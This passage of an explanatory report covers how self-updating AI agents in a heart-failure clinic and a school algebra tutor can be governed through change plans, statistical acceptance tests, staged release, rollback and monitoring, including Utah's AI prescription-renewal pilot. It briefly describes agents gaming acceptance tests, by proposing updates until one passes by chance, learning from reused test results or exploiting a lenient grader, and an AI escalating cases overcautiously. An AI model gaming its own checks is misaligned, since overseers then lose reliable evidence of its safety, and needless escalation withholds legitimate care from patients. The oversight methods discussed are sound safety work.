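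The fourth row, on dose increases, might become the following PCCP entry. The description allows up to 50 new lessons a month, at this clinic only, each linked to its source case. Under the protocol, a pharmacist reads every lesson alongside its source case's full record. Engineers then freeze the batch, test the whole agent on other cases, including those of frail patients and patients with failing kidneys, and compare the results with those of both the original version and the latest one. The impact assessment covers the main risk, that a lesson is used for a patient it doesn't suit, and how the new lessons interact with that month's deletions.

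If the entry also covered lessons about blood results, the pharmacist would probably catch the mistaken one about potassium by comparing it with the source record. The cap on the number of lessons makes such careful reading possible. At five minutes per lesson, reading 50 takes just over four hours, while reading all 800 from a month of cases would take about 67. DxEvolve's second thousand cases added little accuracy, so a cap may reduce accuracy only slightly. But the plan has to specify who picks the 50, because if the agent picks them by its own success scores, popular lessons will displace cautious ones.

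Changes can add up even when each one is reviewed. Delegates at the workshop agreed strongly that many small updates can together create a different product, but they were uncertain when that should trigger a reassessment. The clinic could set its own rule, such as a full reassessment every year, or sooner if half the lessons are new since the last one. It also can't simply move items to a freer group once the agent has performed well for a while, because the FDA expects most changes to an authorised plan to need a new application.

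### The same plan for the algebra tutor

No regulator asks for a PCCP covering a school's algebra tutor. A school could still make one a condition of its contract, much as NEDA could have required notice of any new component in Tessa. The plan might contain the following.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Automatic changes | Estimates of each pupil's skills; the difficulty of the next problem, within the year's syllabus; the choice among hints that teachers have approved |
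| Reviewed changes | New hints and shared teaching strategies; changes to prompts; a new underlying model |
| Forbidden changes | Giving full solutions to graded homework; forwarding fewer worrying messages to a teacher; learning from pupils' ratings; teaching younger children |
| Protocol | Teachers check new hints. Testers try the tutor on simulated pupils who are confident and wrong. A sample of real pupils takes a short test without help a week after using the new version. The maker releases updates to everyone else only between half-terms |
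| Impact assessment | Which pupils might lose from each change, and what the changes would do together |

The agent can choose among approved hints automatically because the worst outcome is known: every pupil gets the least useful hint. Teachers' approval doesn't guarantee that a hint is useful, though, and some of CK-12's expert-written help wasn't. The maker should therefore test each hint against giving no help before adding it to the list.

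Notes on individual pupils need separate limits, because the tutor has to use them the next day. The plan could restrict each note to a skill, a date and the answers that support it, and make it expire after half a term, so that one bad week with fractions does not count against a pupil indefinitely. Notes should not be used to update the shared strategies.

The impact assessment matters because changes that look harmless one at a time can do harm together. Revealing the first step sooner or setting an easier problem may help a pupil who is stuck. If the tutor does both, the pupil may have nothing left to work out, even though they will complete more exercises.

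This plan would make the tutor slower to improve, since a better teaching strategy found in the first week of term could not be used until the next half-term. It would also be harder to enforce than a medical one. The FDA can take legal action against a maker that departs from its PCCP, but a school has only its contract. The contract should at least require a log of every change and a saved copy of the approved version, so that a teacher who notices something odd can check the tutor's behaviour against both.

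## Testing an update before it is adopted

Testers can also compare the next update with a saved copy of the approved version. In the heart-failure clinic, that update might be a month's batch of 50 lessons about dose increases. A pharmacist has read them all but can't tell from reading them how the agent will behave once it can retrieve them. The clinic still has to test whether the agent proposes better treatment with the lessons than without them, and whether it has become worse at anything else.

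### From a frozen candidate to a decision

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out a procedure for this decision, which he calls Evidence-Governed Evolution. He is an independent researcher and the paper's only author, and he tested no real agent. The procedure is still useful because it states exactly what an update has to prove:

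1. Engineers freeze the candidate update, memory included, and nobody changes it during the test.
2. Testers draw fresh cases. A case that produced one of the lessons can't count, and neither can one that engineers used to improve the candidate.
3. Testers run the old and new versions on the same cases, so that neither gets an easier set.
4. The candidate has to beat the version now in use on at least one main measure, by enough to matter in practice.
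5. On every protected ability, the candidate may not fall below a fixed reference by more than the non-inferiority margin. The fixed reference is one approved version that stays the same from update to update.
6. The candidate has to obey every absolute rule, such as limits on its tools and data. No test score can make up for breaking one.

The clinic has to choose the measures, margins and fixed reference before anyone sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever measure happened to improve. For the batch of lessons, the main measure might be the share of dose proposals that a panel of clinicians judges correct. Protected abilities might include responding to high potassium, warning about drug interactions and treating frail patients safely.

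Each subgroup needs its own margin. If frail patients make up 10% of cases and the agent's score for them drops by 15 points, the overall score drops by only 1.5 points. A test with a 2-point margin on the overall score could pass that update.

A candidate can also fail because there isn't enough evidence. Lonkar keeps the old version in that case too, but recommends recording the result as inconclusive, since a larger test might show that the update is good. The rule that an update must be better than the old version needs an exception for forced changes. If the supplier withdraws the underlying model, the clinic may be unable to keep the old version and might accept a replacement that is no worse.

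### How approved updates add up to a worse system

Comparing each update with the original version keeps small permitted losses from accumulating. Suppose the agent gets 90% of proposals right and each update may lose up to 2 percentage points against the previous version. Ten updates could bring it down to 70% without any of them breaking the rule. If testers compare each update with the original version, the limit stays at 88% however many updates there are.

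Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials, where a new drug can sometimes be approved if it is not much worse than the last one. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that sorts patients into two groups. Each update could lose up to 5 points of sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the software clears), as long as it improved the other.

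In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. A maker might produce such a series without meaning harm, for example by simplifying the software. In another simulation, the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

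| Approval policy | Steadily worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, limiting the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, with more room for error after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

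Comparing each update only with the latest version lowered sensitivity by about 7 points in the first simulation, and specificity by about as much. But comparing only with the first version worked badly in the second simulation, because the first version was so poor that almost any later version could outperform it, including ones much worse than the version then in use. Comparing with the first version sets a minimum standard for updates, but it doesn't preserve improvements made since.

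Lonkar's rule has the same gap for protected abilities. If the heart-failure agent's response to high potassium improved from 90% to 96% correct, a later update could lower it to 88% and still pass, because the rule compares it only with the original reference. The clinic could close this gap by also comparing protected abilities with the latest version, as the FDA's intensive-care example does, or with every approved version.

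Feng and colleagues propose the last two policies in the table. Both treat an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. One policy keeps the expected number of bad approvals below a set limit, 0.2 in any 15 successive rounds in these simulations. Each test uses up part of that allowance, which becomes available again when the test is old enough to drop out of the count. The other policy also gives the maker a larger allowance after the maker proves a real improvement, so a maker with a good record can get further updates approved faster.

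When every update was a large improvement, the more cautious policies took longer to raise sensitivity. Average sensitivity over the simulated period was about 75% under the two proposed policies, 77% when testers compared updates only with the latest version, and 79% when every update was adopted without testing. All the policies eventually reached about 80%.

The proposed policies also fail if the ranking of versions keeps changing. In a simulation where an update could look better one month and worse the next, average sensitivity was 68.7% under the first proposed policy and 71.2% with no updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such protection against bio-creep assumes the data distribution stays the same. A clinic that starts to accept sicker patients breaks that assumption. Feng and colleagues suggest that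 experts do a full review every couple of years, with automated approval in between. They also studied only software that predicts or detects disease, whereas the heart-failure agent proposes treatment, which is harder to score.

The reference has to be replaced eventually because treatment changes. Lonkar allows this if the new reference passes its own test against the old one, but the permitted losses add up. With a 2-point margin for updates and three changes of reference that may each lose 1 point, the agent could end up 5 points below the original. The clinic would know this limit in advance, but it holds only if the patients and measures stay the same, so it would not cover a move to sicker patients.

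### How many cases the test needs

Lonkar's rule doesn't use the observed difference between two versions directly. It uses a lower bound, a cautious estimate that allows for chance and for errors by an automated grader:

lower bound = d − √(2 ln(1/e) / n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c) / m)

Here d is the average difference between the two versions according to the automated grader, on a scale where 1 is 100 points, and n is the number of test cases. The average amount by which the grader overstates the difference is w. Testers estimate w on m separate cases scored by both the grader and a trusted procedure, such as a panel of clinicians. The two square roots are the radii, or allowances for chance, and e and c are the permitted probabilities of error.

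To pass, the update must obey the absolute rules. The lower bound on the change must also reach the required gain on at least one main measure and stay above minus the margin on every protected measure.

The permitted probabilities shrink as the agent proposes more candidates:

e = c = 3α / (π² j² R)

In this formula, α is the total probability of error over the series of updates, j is the candidate's place in the series and R is the number of measures. Without this correction, an agent could propose useless updates until one passed by chance. Rejected candidates also count towards j, and nobody may restart the numbering.

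Suppose the clinic allows a total error of 0.05, uses five measures and wants the first radius to be 0.05, or 5 points. For the first candidate, e is about 0.003, so the test needs 2 × ln(1/0.003) / 0.05², or about 4,600 cases per measure. For the tenth, e is a hundred times smaller, so the test needs about 8,300.

Checking the grader to the same radius takes four times as many cases, because doubling the range of possible values quadruples the number of cases needed. The difference between two versions can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, while the grader's error in that difference can lie anywhere from −2 to 2.

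At 40 cases a day, the clinic sees about 800 a month. The table assumes that one set of cases can serve all five measures, which is possible if the measures concern the same patients. It also shows what would happen if 30 such clinics pooled their cases.

| | Test cases | Cases to check the grader | Time for one clinic | Time for 30 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 4,637 | 18,548 | 29 months | 1 month |
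| Tenth candidate | 8,321 | 33,284 | 52 months | 1.7 months |

A single clinic can't test monthly updates this way. Even at five minutes a case, checking the grader for the first candidate would take clinicians about 1,550 hours. Pooling across clinics helps only if they treat similar patients or the test measures each kind of clinic separately.

The clinic also has less evidence than its caseload suggests, because heart-failure patients return often and ten visits by one patient provide less information than single visits by ten patients. Lonkar warns that his formula doesn't hold for such related cases. The clinic also can't test lessons on the cases that produced them, so it would have to divide its caseload between learning and testing.

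A radius of 5 points is also too wide for a small margin. The rule subtracts both radii, so if the candidate and the reference performed equally well and the grader was accurate, the lower bound would typically be −10 points and the update would fail a 2-point margin. If clinicians scored every case, there would be no grader to check, but a radius of 2 points would still require about 29,000 cases. A test set of 823 cases, the size of Hyperscribe's, gives a radius of about 12 points.

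These are minimum figures. Lonkar calculates that, even with only three measures, the first candidate update would need 84,564 cases per measure, counting both kinds, to be almost certain of passing if it really clears the threshold by 10 points.

Going from five measures to ten has a comparatively small effect, raising the number of cases needed per measure by 12%. Protecting a subgroup requires going through more cases because only those from the subgroup count. If one patient in ten is frail, finding 4,637 frail cases means going through about 46,000 cases.

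### When the grader is too generous

The automated grader may favour the new version, perhaps because that version's proposals are longer or sound more confident, so trusting it to save most of this work is risky. If the grader overrated both versions equally, the excess would cancel out and do no harm.

Lonkar simulated that situation in 3,000 campaigns of ten candidate updates each. About half the updates were harmful and lowered the true score by 10 points, while the others raised it by 25. To pass, an update had to show a gain of at least 5 points. When the grader added 25 points to every candidate's score, harmful updates appeared to gain 15. Without a check on the grader, the rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. The other three probably had no harmful updates, since all ten candidates would be good in about one campaign in 1,024.

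Increasing the number of cases per measure from 5,000 to 80,000 left the result at 2,997, because a larger sample measures a biased score more precisely without removing the bias. When the grader added only 10 points, harmful updates appeared to make no difference, and the rule accepted none of them. The near-total failure therefore depends on the numbers Lonkar chose and isn't an estimate of how often real graders fail.

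With the check on the grader, the rule accepted no harmful updates in any of these conditions. But with 5,000 cases for each purpose, it also rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates, even though each was worth 25 points.

The check works only if its cases resemble those in the test. In another simulation, the grader added 25 points during the test but only 5 in the cases used to check it. The rule then accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns, even with 100,000 cases each for the test and the check. The clinic could make the same mistake by checking its grader on routine patients and then relying on it for frail ones, or by checking it on last month's version of the agent, since a new version may write in a style that the grader scores higher.

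### Cheaper tests

Lonkar's formula requires so many cases partly because it allows for two versions that disagree on every case. A batch of lessons will usually change far fewer proposals. Sun, Zeng and colleagues' *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses this in its REUSE method, which counts only the cases where one version succeeds and the other fails. The number of cases needed to detect a given gain is proportional to the share of cases on which the versions disagree.

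If that share is 10%, their formula gives about 400 cases, or two weeks of the clinic's caseload, to detect a true gain of 5 points in the first candidate. The tenth candidate would need about 700 to 1,400 cases, depending on how many earlier updates had passed. These figures aren't directly comparable with Lonkar's, because they cover one test for improvement, with no protected abilities or check on the grader.

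The clinic could use the same idea to save clinicians' time even under Lonkar's rule. If both versions propose the same drug, dose and next blood test, a measure based only on those three things gives them the same score. If the versions disagreed on 10% of the 4,637 test cases, clinicians would have to judge only about 460. They would still need to check the wording separately, since an update could drop a warning without changing the dose.

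REUSE can also use one set of test cases repeatedly, which is normally risky. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that developers are tempted to reuse good medical test sets because these are hard to collect, but each round of results teaches developers something about the test. Sun and colleagues limit this by telling the system that proposes updates only whether each candidate passed. They also require stronger evidence in later rounds, because the system could still learn from these pass-or-fail decisions.

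One experiment tested REUSE on software that learned to classify types of forest, across 200 rounds of proposed changes. With 2,000 test cases, the worst of the usual methods made 89 false promotions in 30 runs, or 20.7% of the changes it accepted. REUSE made none, and its final improvement (7.02 points) was almost the same as the best method's (7.04). A simpler correction for repeated testing also made no false promotions, but it improved the software by only 2.35 points. The experiment covered one task with plentiful data and clear right answers, so the benefit may be smaller in a clinic.

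Test cases would be hard to keep secret in healthcare. When an update fails, clinicians will want to know which patients it would have harmed, and engineers will want to fix the fault. Both are reasonable, but once the engineers have seen a failed case, testers need to replace it with a new one.

Another way to use fewer test cases is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In *PACE* (2026), by the independent researcher ZayxShawn, the test works like a bet. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version gets a case right, or by 0.5 whenever only the old version does. The update passes if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but one early loss raises the number needed to ten. In tests on small language models, PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than keeping any change that raised the score. When no real improvement was available,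 that rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them were useless or harmful.

PACE limits the chance of error to 5% for each candidate but not for the whole series, so about five of 100 useless updates could pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a stricter design that gives each successive change a smaller share of a total error allowance and rejects the change if doubt remains.

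*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a method that limits the expected share of accepted updates that are worse by more than a set margin. On question-answering and programming tasks, the method reduced the share of accepted updates that made the agent worse from 45.59% to 2.78%. However, it measures losses against the version in use, so with a 2-point margin, a series of losses just under 2 points would never count as an error. The method would still need a fixed reference to guard against this cumulative decline, known as bio-creep.

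A sensible approach for the clinic would combine paired tests that count disagreements, a fixed reference for protected abilities, and clinicians' judgement wherever the proposals differ. Nobody has yet tested this combination on a clinical agent.

### Fewer harmful updates, more missed improvements

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that stricter tests may help mainly by reducing the number of updates accepted. The study followed agents that traded in simulated markets and wrote down what they learned. After each of five learning episodes, the researchers froze a copy of the agent's notes and tested it on tasks the agent could not learn from. They compared accepting updates freely with safeguards that required an improvement and limited losses on earlier cases.

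| | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates adopted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved results on unseen tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the acceptance test and results on unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the share of harmful adoptions. But the acceptance test's decisions agreed no better with the results on unseen tasks, so the test had not become better at recognising good updates. For the heart-failure clinic, rejecting some good updates to avoid harmful ones still seems worthwhile. A missed improvement usually leaves patients with the treatment they would have had anyway, whereas a harmful update can put someone in hospital. Rejecting an update that corrects a dangerous fault could also harm patients, but the clinic shouldn't relax the test to let it through faster. It can switch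 off the faulty function until the correction passes.

Letting the agent propose four candidate updates at a time instead of one didn't solve the problem. The best of the four was better than the single candidate, but the acceptance test often failed to choose it, and performance fell on tasks that differed from the training episodes. A plan could therefore limit how many candidates the agent may submit, as well as how many lessons each one contains.

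Lin and colleagues also tested whether agents kept an old ability after learning unrelated things. With one method, performance fell in 20.8% of runs, compared with 23.6% for an agent that kept no notes, but the average drop in those runs was larger, at 5.6 points on the study's scale compared with 3.1. An average over all runs would not show how severe these losses were, so the clinic should check the worst results for each protected ability separately.

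None of the methods reliably corrected a learned rule after the market had changed. The clinic's potassium lesson could go out of date too. Testers could include cases from after the laboratory changes how it handles samples, to see whether the agent still treats high results as probably false. They can also run the candidate with its memory switched off, as the researchers did, to find out whether the new lessons caused an improvement. Trading is very different from medicine, and the percentages may be very different for a clinical agent.

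### What simulated patients and pupils can test

A computer can produce 4,637 simulated patients overnight, which seems to solve the shortage of cases. Simulated users are useful when testers know how the agent should behave and want to check whether it still does. A test set could include 200 patients with dangerously high potassium, more than the clinic might see in years. Testers can also change one detail at a time, such as kidney function or the nurse's tone, and see whether the proposal changes when it should.

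An agent that handles 99% of simulated patients correctly may do worse with real ones, who may mention symptoms in a different order, forget which tablets they take or have an illness that nobody thought to simulate. Adding more simulated patients makes the 99% figure more precise but no more relevant to real patients, just as extra cases didn't help with Lonkar's generous grader. Testers can look for this problem by running the same version of the agent on simulated patients and on real past records, then comparing its mistakes.

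Simulated users may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if the same language model plays both parts. They may reveal more information than real users would, as EvoClinician's simulated patients may have done. Clinicians or teachers should therefore write some of the cases. Testers should also reserve some simulated users that the agent does not encounter while it learns.

| What the test has to find out | Are simulated users enough? | What else it needs |
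|---|---|---|
| Does the agent ever propose more than the maximum dose? | Largely, if testers try many unusual cases | A check built into the software |
| Does it recognise high potassium in a frail patient? | For the cases that testers thought of | Past records, including missed emergencies |
| Do nurses notice a shortened warning? | No | Nurses working with realistic time pressure |
| Do patients have fewer hospital admissions? | No | Follow-up of real patients |
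| Does the tutor reveal an answer after five requests? | Yes, for the kinds of request tried | A sample of real conversations |
| Can pupils solve equations a month later? | No | A test that real pupils take without help |

Learning is especially hard to test because a pupil can learn a topic for the first time only once. Testers can run two versions of the heart-failure agent on the same patient's record, but they need two groups of pupils to compare two versions of the algebra tutor. Suppose half of all pupils pass a later test without help, and the school wants to rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points in the pass rate. It would need about 1,240 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of approving a version that is equally good and a 5% risk of approving one that is 5 points worse. Its 900 pupils would make two groups of 450, enough to rule out only a drop of more than about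 8 points. The school would need even more pupils if whole classes used the same version, because classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results.

A single school can't confirm every half-term update by measuring what pupils learn. The maker could pool results from several schools, or make fewer, larger updates so that each one gets a proper test. Simulated pupils could still screen out obvious failures, such as a tutor that accepts wrong working from a confident child, before any real pupil uses the new version in a limited release.

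## Releasing an update in stages and undoing it

An update that has passed its tests can still fail in real use, for example when a nurse is in a hurry or a patient's latest blood result is missing from the record. Staged release exposes the update to real conditions gradually, so that a fault the tests missed affects few people before somebody stops it. In shadow mode, the update runs on real cases but nobody acts on its output. In a limited release, a small share of patients or pupils gets the update and a person approves each action. In a wider release, everyone gets it and reviewers check a sample of its actions.

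The heart-failure clinic could release its monthly batch of lessons like this. The numbers are illustrative, and the clinic has to set its own before the first stage begins.

| Stage | Entry condition | Stop rule | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: two weeks on every case, with only the pharmacist seeing the update's proposals | The update has passed its offline tests and engineers have frozen it | One proposal that breaks an absolute rule, or too many errors where the two versions disagree | The pharmacist |
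| Limited release: one patient in ten for at least a month, with the nurse and the pharmacist both approving each proposal | Shadow results are within limits, and staff have rehearsed a rollback | One serious harm that the update may have contributed to, or two dangerous proposals, even if staff caught them | Any nurse for one patient; the pharmacist or duty doctor for all |
| Wider release: all patients, with the nurse approving each proposal and the pharmacist checking 10% afterwards | No stop rule has been met, and the limited release included at least 30 frail patients | As above, or too many errors in the pharmacist's sample | As above |

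The nurse must still approve at every stage because the plan of permitted changes forbids removing that step. Only the pharmacist's extra check becomes less frequent. Stopping an update should also be easier than restarting it. A worried duty doctor can stop it without anyone else's agreement, but restarting it requires an explanation of what went wrong.

### Shadow mode

The best argument for shadow mode comes from TORTUS, a tool in the AI Airlock that listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes. The question was when such a tool stops documenting a consultation and starts to influence clinical decisions, for example by suggesting a diagnostic code. The MHRA reports that one safeguard worked in offline tests but had no significant effect in real use. Possible out-of-scope content appeared in about 39% of real notes without guardrails and about 20% with them.

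These figures are the percentage of notes containing something that might go beyond the tool's purpose, not the rate of confirmed errors, and a note can go out of scope without harming anyone. The single safeguard may also have had an effect too small to detect. But a maker with only the offline results would have relied on a safeguard with no demonstrated benefit in the clinic.

In two weeks, the heart-failure clinic would see about 400 cases. If the old and new versions disagreed on 10% of them, the pharmacist would have 40 pairs of proposals to compare, plus a sample of the cases where the versions agreed, in case both were wrong.

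Shadow mode can't show how nurses would respond to the new version's proposals, because they never see them. It also can't show what the new version's doses would have done, because the patient takes the dose that the old version proposed. The problem is worse for the algebra tutor. Testers can log the first hint the new version would have given, but the pupil replies to the old version's hint, so the new version's later hints are based on a conversation shaped by the old one.

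### Why learning stops during a limited release

Releasing the update to one patient in ten at the clinic exposes four patients a day, or 80 in a month. If the update endangers one patient in 100, a full release would endanger about eight people that month, and the limited release about one. The limited release has a 55% chance of including at least one such patient, so a month without incidents is weak evidence of safety. The main benefit of a limited release is that it exposes fewer people.

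That evidence becomes even weaker if the agent continues to learn. With four cases a day, it would write 80 lessons by the end of the month. If it reused each lesson immediately, every lesson would create a new version, so the version that passed the tests would have advised only one patient and the version about to reach everyone would have advised none. The agent can still draft lessons, but they have to wait for the next batch. In shadow mode, even drafting is risky, because the agent would be drawing lessons about its proposals from patients who received different treatment.

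The supplier's model has to stay the same too. If engineers fix a fault partway through, the fixed agent is a new candidate update and the count of cases starts again. Only facts about individual people can change, within limits that testers have already checked. For example, the clinic's agent still has to take into account that a patient has developed asthma, and the tutor still has to use yesterday's notes on a pupil.

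Nurses may also check proposals less carefully once the update seems reliable, a tendency that MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) warns about. This is one reason to have the pharmacist check separately.

### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah is testing on real prescriptions whether an AI system can safely be given more authority in stages. The system, from the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It verifies the patient's identity and prescription, looks up dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It may not start a drug or change a dose. The trial does not cover agents that rewrite themselves.

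The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft. It lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but not the scores needed to pass. The state has since changed the first step so that each group of medications needs its own 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, 250 renewals, mostly for blood-pressure tablets, could have allowed blood thinners to advance as well.

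Later Utah pilots do have pass marks. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* gives the pass marks for Legion Health, another renewal service. Utah also has stricter rules for "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI may diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians review every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients in the signed agreement; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 renewals | Hundreds of cases, each with two physicians |
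| Pass mark for the next step | None in the signed agreement | More than 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the conditions that must halt the AI |
| Physicians review cases afterwards | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 renewals, with more than 99% agreement to advance | Weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5 to 10% a month | Random monthly checks | At least 10% a month |

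Pass marks are only a rough filter with a sample this size. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass Legion's first gate about one time in eight.

As of August 2026, Doctronic was still in the first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the state's data for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician had approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This measure is lenient because it counts a case as approved even if one of the two physicians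 objected. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small.

The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. About three months into the Doctronic trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit yet. In a small group of patients, the absence of incidents is reassuring only about common harms.

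Physicians judged 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Out of 100 requests, that could turn about nine escalations into renewals, bringing total renewals to 81. One in nine renewals would then be a kind of case that the reviewed version escalated. The signed agreement allows clinical outcomes to feed into the AI's training but has no rule for restarting the count when the system changes.

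Agreement rates also can't reveal what neither the AI nor the physician knew. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that dispensing records lack laboratory values and that this matters most in chronic disease, the subject of the trial. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full records, partly on the grounds that the list of permitted drugs already excludes those needing routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the signed agreement includes spironolactone, the drug in the clinic's potassium example, and chlorthalidone, for which the memorandum proposes blood tests. The state has since removed two other drugs from the list, flecainide and butalbital.

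The sharpest dispute has been over who can stop the trial. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that physicians were reviewing every renewal. That was true in the first phase, but in later phases physicians will not review every renewal before the patient gets the drug. The board can only advise. The state's AI office can end the trial at any time, but the agreement names no event that would stop it automatically. The care pathway pilots are better designed in this respect, because a severe adverse event returns them to full physician review.

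Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, thought the trial had meaningful safeguards but found no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The results of that evaluation would be a better basis for leaving the first phase than the company's own figures.

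### What a rollback has to restore

If a stop rule is met, the clinic needs a working version to return to. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. An agent with a memory is harder to restore, because its behaviour depends on parts that may have changed at different times. If engineers restore last month's prompt but leave this month's memory, the agent will keep retrieving the bad lesson. They have to restore the whole configuration at once, including the scores that rank lessons. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, they can't do this, and staff need a way to work without the agent.

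The simplest way to undo an update is to restore a complete saved copy of the agent. This removes everything the agent has learned since the copy was saved, including good lessons and, more dangerously, facts about patients. Developers should therefore store those facts separately from lessons, so that a rollback doesn't erase the record of a newly discovered allergy.

The alternative is to delete the bad lesson and everything derived from it. Merged lessons are easy to find if the agent records their sources, but lessons influenced indirectly are harder to trace. Suppose a bad lesson leads the agent to postpone potassium tests, and it then writes, "Patients with postponed tests rarely report problems." The agent wouldn't have written the new lesson without the bad one, even though the new lesson doesn't mention it. Reviewers can find such lessons if the decision log lists what the agent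 retrieved in each case. They should treat every lesson from a case that used the bad one as suspect until someone has read it.

Monthly batches make this search manageable because each new generation of lessons has to wait for the next release. An agent that reuses lessons immediately could build dozens of generations on a bad lesson within a month.

### Rolling back the heart-failure agent

Suppose July's batch contains a lesson that patients who feel well on a beta-blocker, a standard heart-failure drug that slows the heart, can double the dose after one week instead of two. Ten working days into the limited release, 40 patients have had the updated agent and 12 of them have had their dose increased early. Two frail patients faint with a very slow pulse, and the duty doctor stops the release.

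1. Nurses return to the clinic's written protocol for all 40 patients, and a doctor sees the two who fainted.
2. Engineers save the faulty configuration and its logs for the investigation, then restore June's version in full.
3. They bring over facts recorded since June. One woman has just received a diagnosis of asthma, which some beta-blockers can worsen, and June's memory doesn't include it.
4. They quarantine the draft lessons from the 40 patients. One reads, "Dizziness in the first week usually passes without a dose change." The 360 or so drafts from other patients can stay in the queue, because June's version handled those cases.
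5. Before switching June's version back on, the pharmacist runs it on the 40 patients' current records.

The last step carries another danger, because June's version finds 12 patients ahead of its schedule and proposes returning all of them to their earlier dose. That may be right for a patient with a slow pulse, but for someone who has adapted to the higher dose, a sudden cut can bring on a fast heartbeat or worsen the heart failure. So a doctor has to decide each of the 12 doses individually, and the agent should make no beta-blocker proposals for these patients until the doctor has entered a new starting point.

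The rollback prevents further early dose increases, but it can't undo the doses already taken or the two faints. The clinic can use the log to identify the other ten patients and call them that day.

### Rolling back the algebra tutor

After the October half-term, two classes with 60 pupils get a version of the tutor that shows the first step of an equation sooner. After one week, a test that pupils take without help is inconclusive. By December, 45% of these pupils can solve the test equations alone, compared with 60% in the other classes. The head of mathematics stops the release, and the maker restores October's version.

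The tutor's current estimates of these pupils' skills are too high because they come from answers given with extra help. If the restored tutor kept them, it would set harder problems just as it stopped showing the first step, and a 13-year-old who had been getting nearly everything right would suddenly fail. Some pupils would conclude that they are bad at algebra. October's estimates would be too low, because they leave out what the pupils have learned since. A short quiz without help would give the tutor a better starting point.

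The maker might offer to soften the change by withdrawing the extra help gradually over a fortnight, but that would create a third version of the tutor, which nobody has tested. The teacher can ease the transition instead by working through first steps with the class, while the restored tutor behaves as it did in October.

The pupils can't get the half-term back, but their teacher can reteach the topic in place of whatever was planned for January. If the school has used the December results to place pupils in ability groups, it should review those decisions, because restoring the software will not move anyone back up to a higher group.

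## Monitoring the system in use

The clinic caught July's faulty batch within ten working days because two patients fainted. But a lesson that harms one patient in 1,000 could go unnoticed through testing, limited release and several months of full use. Monitoring has to find such faults, and also those that appear later because the patients, the staff or the supplier's model have changed.

### What to measure

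| Measure | Heart-failure agent | Algebra tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Hospital admissions, falls, dangerous potassium levels, deaths | Results of tests that pupils take without AI help |
| Errors by severity | Wrong proposals, sorted by the harm they would do if a nurse accepted them | Wrong mathematics, answers given away, worrying messages that never reach a teacher |
| Subgroups | Frail patients, patients with failing kidneys | Pupils with the lowest marks, pupils still learning English |
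| Behaviour outside the intended purpose | Advice on dialysis or on other illnesses | Counselling, or help with graded homework |
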